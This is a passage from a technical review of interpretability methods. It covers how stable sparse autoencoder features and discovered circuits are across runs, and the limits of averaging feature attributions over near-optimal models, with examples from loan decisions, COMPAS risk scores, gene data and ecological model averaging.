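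Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that many unstable features result from such different divisions. Unstable features from different runs had different individual directions but lay in largely the same subspace. The researchers reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

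Removing the unstable features also harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of the unstable features' descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. A single SAE may therefore be a reasonable guide to a layer's main content, but a poor basis for claims about one rare feature.

### Whether a lower loss gives better features

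Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. The measures included how well the SAE preserved the language model's predictions, whether single features matched known concepts, and whether switching features off removed one concept without affecting others.

Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features in nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK SAEs but scored best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction, but most types of SAE became worse at isolating concepts. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on some of those words because more specific features activate instead.

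Some of these tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rejects two of the five tests on which Matryoshka did best, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. In some versions, scores on both fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, then trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. On several tests, a different variant scored best with each seed. This weakens the case for Matryoshka, but the other three tests still suggest that reconstruction is an incomplete guide.

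As training data increases, an SAE's reconstruction also levels off long before its features stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the full-data level, but only 29% of the features in one TopK variant had a close match in the full-data SAE. With 5 million, only 2% did. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same initial weights. With different seeds, the agreement could be even lower.

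Testing whether an SAE finds the correct features requires artificial activations whose features are known. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Alexis D., 2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was almost perfect, yet no SAE recovered the full set of true features. The best matches between learned and true features typically had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the target of 0.95. Every run ended in the same kind of state, so repeating the training would not have exposed the error.

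SAEs can also score well without learning much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs whose decoder directions were kept close to their random starting values preserved the language model's predictions about as well as fully trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could have features with high-scoring descriptions. Few of those features reappeared with a new seed, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that was not visible in the description scores.

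### Combining several autoencoders

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways of combining SAEs. Their version of bagging trains $J$ SAEs on the same data with different seeds and averages the reconstructions. Boosting trains the SAEs one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up the reconstructions.

Averaging the outputs doesn't merge the features. For bagging, the combined reconstruction is

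$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J \hat a^{(j)} = \sum_{j=1}^J\sum_i \frac{c_i^{(j)}}{J}\, f_i^{(j)} + \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^J b_{\text{dec}}^{(j)},$$

which is a single SAE containing all $J$ dictionaries, with every coefficient divided by $J$. An average of importance scores for 20 input variables is still a list of 20 scores. But eight dictionaries of 16,384 features make a list of 131,072, and if each has 64 active features per token, the analyst has 512 to interpret instead of 64.

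The researchers compared ensembles of eight SAEs with one large SAE that had the same total number of features. To score stability, they found each feature's most similar counterpart in any of four repeat runs and averaged those similarities.

| Language model | Measure | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Variance explained | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| | Stability | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
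| Pythia 160M | Variance explained | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| | Stability | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| | Stability | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting improved both measures on all three models. Bagging improved stability but reconstructed worse than the large SAE on two of them.

The stability gains are less impressive than they look. Bagging doesn't change the features of the SAEs it combines. Those SAEs are also smaller than the large SAE, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Comparing an ensemble with one of its own members is also misleading, because each repeat run of the ensemble contains eight dictionaries in which to find a match, so the score would rise even if the features were no more reliable. For example, a feature with a 10% chance of appearing in any one dictionary has a 34% chance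 of appearing in at least one of four dictionaries, but a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of the 32 dictionaries in four ensembles.

Results on practical tasks were mixed. When the researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the confidence intervals for the ensembles and the large SAE overlapped on all four data sets. They also tried to remove gender bias from a classifier of professions by switching off 20 features. A score of 1 would match a classifier trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, boosting scored 0.066, the large SAE 0.047 and bagging 0.021. Bagging probably did badly because its dictionary contains near-copies, so switching off 20 features may remove only a few distinct ones. The gains from boosting are small, and this is one of the tests that Chanin considers unreliable.

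Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the longer list by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often across seeds, and briefly training the result. This method resembles stability selection. The new SAE was the same size as an ordinary one, had fewer unstable features and explained nearly as much variance. However, the method discards rare features that may be real, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

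Direct evidence on ensembles of SAEs is limited and comes mainly from these two studies. Neither tested whether an ensemble recovers more of a known set of features than the single SAE with the lowest loss. Changing the method may help more than combining runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder by optimising the coefficients separately for each activation. Their method recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings, and on real models its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six types of SAE.

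### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers also explain language models by looking for circuits, small sets of connections that each carry out a particular task. They score each connection by how much the output changes when they replace its value with one from a contrasting prompt. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. Testing every connection this way is slow, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients.

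In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated this search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts for each of three language models and three tasks. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections.

Changing the search settings could matter even more. One task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentioned. For the same Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only about three connections in common. Yet the circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts. This is the Rashomon effect again, among circuits instead of models. For the other two tasks, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on roughly 70% to 80% of prompts, so we can learn little from their overlap about how the model works.

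Better scoring can remove some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how the method weights gradients. When they resampled the prompts, the circuits they found overlapped at least as much as with the original weighting.

Rewording the prompts is different, because the language model may actually use other connections. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses a singular or plural verb. The circuits for their sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits from both groups can be correct, since they describe different sentences. But a researcher who finds only one circuit may misjudge how the model will behave on other sentences. In one case, a change to the model based on one sentence's circuit was expected to encourage plural verbs, but on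 another sentence it encouraged singular ones.

Méloux and colleagues found more agreement when they paraphrased prompts, with an average overlap of 80%. They compared circuits averaged over whole sets of prompts, which may hide differences between individual templates. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 80% across 100 resamples. They also suggest reporting a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single one. They caution that a unique circuit could exist even when results are unstable, because some of the variation comes from small samples and approximate scores.

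## What an averaged explanation describes

An explanation averaged over many models is usually more stable than one from a single model, but it can describe a model that nobody uses or a mechanism that no model contains. This is a serious problem for someone refused a loan, who needs an explanation of the bank's model, but less so for a scientist studying a disease, who has less reason to favour any one model.

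### The refused applicant and the scientist

Suppose a bank decides applications with a model that uses only $x_1$. The bank also trained nine near-optimal models that rely on $x_2$ instead, but never used them. Averaging all ten explanations gives $x_2$ 90% of the credit. An applicant who improves $x_2$ alone will get the same decision, so the average is wrong for that applicant, even if it is stable.

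Chen and colleagues measured how misplaced credit affects loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then replaced as many as ten of the top features with their average values, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they ranked features by interventional SHAP than by observational SHAP, which can also credit features that the model doesn't use. The experiment compared attribution methods, not ensembles, but explanations of unused models can likewise credit features that the model in use doesn't rely on.

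The bank could instead deploy the ensemble itself. Averaged gradients or SHAP values would then describe the deployed model exactly, although averaged permutation scores wouldn't. But the bank would have to train, store and run 20 networks instead of one, and Ganesh and colleagues note that training many models can be expensive, especially large ones. The bank would also give up any model simple enough to read directly, since a customer can follow one small decision tree but not an average of 20. It could train a single network to imitate the ensemble, as Zhou and colleagues did for DNA sequences, but it would then have to explain that network to applicants instead of the ensemble.

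Applicants may also want to know what to change before they apply again, and by then the bank may have replaced its model. Ganesh and colleagues report that advice based on one near-optimal model often fails for another. Knowing what many plausible replacements have in common is therefore useful to applicants, even if the bank never deploys an ensemble.

To study the scientist's case, Chen and colleagues took real gene expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the expression of 40 of the 1,000 genes and adding noise. When they explained a lasso fitted to these data, observational SHAP values also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional values did. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, improved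 the interventional ranking by a similar amount. The elastic net took seconds to tune and fit, while calculating the observational values took six hours.

Averaging over models is a third way to spread credit. Spreading credit helps a biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests, who can discard false leads later but won't test a gene that is missing from the list. It is less suitable for a final claim about causes, because some of the credit goes to stand-ins such as $x_2$ in the two-feature example.

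Accounting for correlations in the data doesn't make a score causal either. Suppose a model's prediction is $x_2$, the features have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 for the case being explained. Interventional SHAP gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 0 and 1, and observational SHAP gives 0.4 and 0.6. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines scores by what would happen if someone changed a feature. These causal scores are 0 and 1 if the two features merely share a cause, but 0.4 and 0.6 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$. The scientist can't determine which case applies by averaging more models fitted to the same data.

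### Cancellation, separate mechanisms and shared errors

When models give a feature attributions with opposite signs, the average can be zero. This is helpful if the signs are noise, as with the two irrelevant features in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, but misleading if each sign reflects a real possibility. Suppose a drug harms patients with a certain gene variant and helps everyone else. One patient hasn't been tested for the variant, and two models use different clues to infer whether the patient has it. One model gives the drug an attribution of +1 and the other gives −1. If both are equally likely to be right, zero is a sensible forecast of the drug's effect on this patient, even though the drug will either help or harm them.

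Averaging absolute values prevents this cancellation but also stops noise from cancelling. If a feature's attributions are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, their absolute values average about 0.8, no matter how many models the analyst trains.

Effects can also cancel across patients within one model. Fisher and colleagues show that a treatment can matter for prediction even if its average effect is zero. Suppose half the patients, chosen at random, receive a treatment that raises the outcome by 1 in one known subgroup and lowers it by 1 in another of equal size. Permutation importance still detects the treatment, because shuffling the treatment column changes its value for half the patients and adds 0.5 to the best model's squared loss.

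Averages are also misleading when the models fall into separate groups. Suppose 60 of 100 near-optimal models attribute a disease to an infection and 40 attribute it to an immune fault. If each model gives its own cause a score of 1 and the other 0, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. These suggest that the disease has two partial causes, but each model attributes it to only one. The 60–40 split may also reflect only how often training produces each kind of model, not how likely each cause is.

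Plotting the distribution of each feature's score, as RID does, would show two peaks for each feature. But the plots would look the same if 40 models used both features, 20 used only the infection and 40 used neither. To distinguish these cases, the analyst has to group whole explanations and report each group separately.

When every model shares an error, adding models makes the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose an irrelevant feature should score zero, but each model's score has a shared error of 0.3 and a separate random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 models, the usual 95% interval for the average score typically runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. With 2,500 models, it typically runs from about 0.28 to 0.32, even further from including the correct score of zero.

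Fisher and colleagues showed a similar problem with larger samples. They simulated outcomes that had curved relationships with two features, then estimated each feature's importance using only linear models. An interval designed to cover all near-optimal models usually contained the true importance when the curvature was moderate, but not when it was strong. An ordinary bootstrap interval, based on one fitted model per resample, began to fail at weaker curvature. Increasing the sample from 400 to 800 rows generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

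Even models from different developers can share errors. Ganesh and colleagues describe how developers adopt popular architectures or default settings without checking whether they suit the problem, which makes their models behave alike. So if two teams made the same conventional choices, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The mean, the range and unanimous rankings

Instead of an average, Fisher and colleagues report the range of importance across near-optimal models. They first define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

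$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss after shuffling the feature}}{\text{expected loss before shuffling}}.$$

A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set:

$$\left[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\right].$$

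For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and squared loss, its reliance on $x_1$ is

$$1 + \frac{2\beta_1}{\text{loss}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, x_1) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)\right].$$

In the two-feature example, model A has a loss of 1 and coefficients of 1 and 0, so its reliance on $x_1$ is 3.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose a third option: report only statements that hold in every near-optimal model. They keep a feature if its attribution has the same sign in all of these models. They rank one kept feature above another only if its attribution is at least as large in absolute value in every model. Pairs on which the models disagree stay unranked, so the result is a partial order.

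The table applies all three approaches to the two-feature example, using every linear model within a tolerance of the best.

| | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Range of reliance on $x_1$ | 1.2 to 6.7 | 1.0 to 8.8 |
| Range of reliance on $x_2$ | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| Signs on which all models agree | $x_1$ is positive | none |

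The mean is correct here only because the example uses exact expected losses. For linear models with squared loss, the near-optimal coefficients form an ellipsoid centred on the best model, so an even average over the whole set gives the best model's coefficients. On real data, the mean would equal the fitted coefficients, including their errors. It also doesn't show how weakly the data constrain the split between the two features.

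The range shows this uncertainty, but it depends heavily on the tolerance. At 0.01, every near-optimal model relies on $x_1$. At 0.02, model B enters the set and no single feature is indispensable. Separate ranges don't show that models relying less on one feature rely more on the other, so an analyst who sees the two lower limits of 1.0 at this tolerance might drop both features, which would double the loss. The upper limits come from extreme models. At 0.01, the upper limit of 6.7 comes from a model with coefficients of 1.71 and −0.71.

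Unanimous statements are the most cautious. At 0.01, the only one is that $x_1$ raises the outcome, which is true, and at 0.02 there are none. A single model that contradicts a statement removes it, so unanimity becomes rarer as the set grows. If each of 100 independent models has a 2% chance of reversing two features, all 100 will agree only 13% of the time.

Laberge and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this caution with five neural networks trained on simulated data. The outcome depended on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in exactly the same way, more weakly on $x_3$, and not at all on $x_4$. At a point where all four features had the same value, the true formula gives SHAP values of about 4.54 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The average of the five networks gave 3.90 for $x_1$ and 4.65 for $x_2$, which falsely ranks $x_2$ first. Four networks agreed with that order, but the network with the second-lowest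 test error reversed it. The partial order was correct in ranking both features above $x_3$, leaving them unranked against each other, and dropping $x_4$ because the sign of its SHAP value varied across the networks.

They also prove that averaging never contradicts the partial order, provided the averaged models are in the near-optimal set and the attribution method is linear in the model. An analyst who switches from an average to a partial order therefore loses some claims but gains none.

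On real data, Laberge and colleagues predicted house prices with additive models. In the best model, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price of the cheapest house, but the sign of this effect varied among models with only about $200 more error. For one of the most expensive houses, overall quality was the most important feature in every near-optimal model. However, the researchers kept only one feature from each highly correlated pair before fitting. This made the models' explanations more consistent, but only because the arbitrary choice between correlated features had already been made.

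Two studies of COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives defendants risk scores, show how these reports relate to a deployed model. Fisher and colleagues couldn't inspect the tool, so they trained flexible models to predict its violence scores for defendants in Florida. The near-optimal models' reliance ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex, and from 1.77 to 3.61 for age, prior offences and type of charge. These ranges don't overlap, but their 95% confidence limits do, with an upper limit of 1.73 for the first range and a lower limit of 1.62 for the second. To apply the ranges to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that at least one near-optimal model relied on each group of features as much as COMPAS did, directly or through unmeasured stand-ins.

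Laberge and colleagues compared two defendants, a 22-year-old Black man with a COMPAS score of 6 and a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. Their best model attributed part of the gap to race, but in others with a loss at most 2% higher, race had the opposite sign. Age ranked first in all of these models. This shows that the gap has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve racial bias, but not that COMPAS arrived at the scores that way. Like the refused loan applicant, the defendant with the higher score can't learn from other models why COMPAS scored him as it did.

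### Summed model weights in ecology

Ecologists have used averages over models for longer than most machine learning researchers, and have argued about how to interpret them. A common procedure is to fit a regression for each combination of candidate variables and give each one an Akaike weight,

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\Delta_j/2}}{\sum_k e^{-\Delta_k/2}},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference between model $j$'s AIC and the lowest AIC. The importance of a variable is then the sum of the weights of all models that contain it. According to a help page for the R software, AICcmodavg's *Compute Importance Values of Variable*, this is appropriate only if as many models include the variable as leave it out. Otherwise a variable could score highly just because the ecologist put it in most of the models.

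In *Ecologists overestimate the importance of predictor variables in model averaging* (2014), Galipaud and colleagues tested summed weights on simulated data. Even variables unrelated to the outcome received a wide range of summed weights, and neither larger samples nor a different criterion fixed this. They concluded that no threshold could safely separate real effects from false ones.

A short calculation explains the result. With a large sample and uncorrelated variables, a variable's summed weight is approximately

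$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-z^2/2}},$$

where $z$ is its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. An irrelevant variable therefore can't score below 0.27. Its median score is 0.32, and it exceeds 0.5 about 16% of the time and 0.71 about 5% of the time. These figures don't depend on the sample size, because the distribution of $z$ doesn't.

Summed weights don't measure the size of an effect either. With 10,000 rows and variances of 1, a coefficient of 0.1 gives a $z$ of about 10 and a weight of almost exactly 1. A coefficient of 1 gives the same weight.

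Giam and Olden (2016) defended summed weights, objecting that the simulations generated data in a biased way and that the test wrongly required the weights to match the share of variance each variable explains. Galipaud, Gillingham and Dechaume-Moncharmont replied in *A farewell to the sum of Akaike weights* (2017) that the weights were still very imprecise with Giam and Olden's own simulation code. The second objection has some merit, since a measure can be useful without measuring explained variance. But an ecologist who calls a summed weight "importance" invites readers to treat it as the size of an effect.

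In *Model averaging and muddled multimodel inferences*, Cade (2015) argues that summed weights measure the importance of models, not variables. One example uses four variables to predict the first-year college grades of 20 students. The table compares the summed weights with relative effects, which Cade calculated by comparing the variables within each model and then averaging over models.

| Variable | Summed weight | Relative effect |
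|---|---|---|
| SAT maths score | 0.997 | 1.00 |
| SAT verbal score | 0.835 | 0.52 |
| School maths grade | 0.654 | 0.47 |
| School English grade | 0.147 | 0.14 |

Both columns rank the variables in the same order, but the verbal score looks nearly as important as the maths score by its summed weight and only about half as important by its effect. (The English grade can fall below 0.27 because the analysis used a version of AIC with a larger penalty for small samples.)

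Cade also objects to averaging coefficients when variables are correlated. The coefficient for the SAT maths score was 0.0032 in a model with only that variable and 0.0020 in the model with all four. Cade argues that these two numbers have different units, because a coefficient measures the effect of the part of a variable that the others don't explain, and that part varies less when the model has more variables. Rescaling the coefficients to the full model raised their average from 0.0024 to 0.0029.

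Both coefficients are in grade points per SAT point, but they measure different things because the models hold different variables constant. That is a reason not to average them without saying what the result means. Cade accepts averaging whole predictions, which mean the same thing in every model.

In Cade's view, averaged coefficients need common units and should also cluster around a single peak, which rules out the two groups of disease models above. Each coefficient must also make sense by itself, and in models with interactions it usually doesn't. Some machine learning researchers report the share of near-optimal models that include a feature. Similar cautions apply to this share, which measures how often good models use the feature, not how much they rely on it.

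### Averaging explanation methods for one model

An analyst can also keep the model fixed and average the results of several explanation methods. This doesn't address disagreement between models, and it can mix answers to different questions. In the mortality example by Chen and colleagues, averaging the interventional and observational SHAP scores would wrongly suggest that the model used body mass index a little.

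In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested combinations of ten attribution methods on image networks. Each method ranked small patches of an image by importance. The researchers combined the rankings by averaging them or by using one of four voting rules, such as giving each patch points for its place in every ranking. They then masked the top 20 patches and measured how well the network still classified the images. Lower scores are better because masking more important patches should make classification worse.

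| | Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Skin images (DermaMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Voting with all ten methods | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Voting after filtering | 0.30–0.32 | 0.48–0.49 |

Plain averaging was worse than the best single method on both data sets. Voting did better after the researchers kept only the top few explanations whose differences from the combined ranking fitted the voting rule's assumptions about random error. Part of the improvement may come from dropping poor methods, as Gyawali and colleagues also got better results after discarding poor models.

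The gain also depended on the measure. When Xu and colleagues counted how many predictions changed after masking, the best single method did better than the filtered votes on the photographs, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43 (lower is again better). Filtered voting still did better on the skin images. Both measures test whether the patches matter to the network. To learn which parts of a skin image indicate disease, a doctor would need to compare the patches with independent medical evidence.
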